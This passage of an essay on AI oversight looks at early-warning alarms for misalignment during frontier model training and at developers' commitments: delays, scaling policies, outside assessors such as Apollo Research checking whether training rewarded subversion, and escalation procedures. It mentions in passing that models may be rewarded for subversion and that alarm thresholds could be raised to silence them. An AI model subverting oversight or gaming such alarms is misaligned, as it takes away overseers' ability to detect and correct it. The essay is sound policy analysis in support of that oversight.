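People sometimes take costly precautions without evidence against a particular model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. It may be easier to persuade a company to adopt a cautious rule for every model than to persuade it that one expensive model has gone wrong.

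### What developers have promised to do

Greenblatt's most useful exception for an early warning is an enforceable commitment made in advance. He suggests a legally binding contract, in effect a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. The sceptics would agree to the response while they still expected no alarm, so nobody would have to persuade them during a run.

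Developers' published policies don't appear to contain a commitment of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes three developers' promises about outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". These passages leave the decision with the developer, and none specifies a response to an internal signal.

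In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin adds that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. That gap matters for early warning because a developer has the best chance of correcting a model while it is still in training or only employees use it. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that the company had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos, which suggest that it is willing to make such decisions but don't oblige it to.

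Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how one of them turned out. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that would match the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It finished in October and took the goal off the roadmap. Outsiders can check a promise to build something, like this one, but an alarm needs a promise about what happens when a reading crosses a threshold.

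Outsiders are starting to get more access to these readings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Access and a right to publish make it harder to ignore a warning quietly, but they don't require anyone to stop a training run.

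*Embedded Assessments* proposes making a named senior employee accountable for reviewing such findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, particularly serious ones would go to a government body. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it intended to follow. Mathur reports that Amodei goes further and wants regulators to have the power to block training or internal use when the risks are unacceptable, because he considers voluntary commitments insufficient.

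Anthropic's new waiting period may help even without a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company plans not to use it for research aimed at making AI more capable. Investigators could use those days to follow up on internal signals without anyone first having to agree that the signals were alarming.

If only 9% of alarms are true, no developer will commit to abandoning a run at each one, but it might commit to saving the flagged checkpoint, restricting what the model can do, and giving investigators a fixed number of days to look for bad behaviour. If they found any, the developer would return to an earlier checkpoint; otherwise, it would resume training and give the readings to an outside evaluator. The developer would have to fix the features, the baseline and the threshold before training began, since staff under pressure to finish a run could otherwise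 raise the threshold until the alarm stopped.
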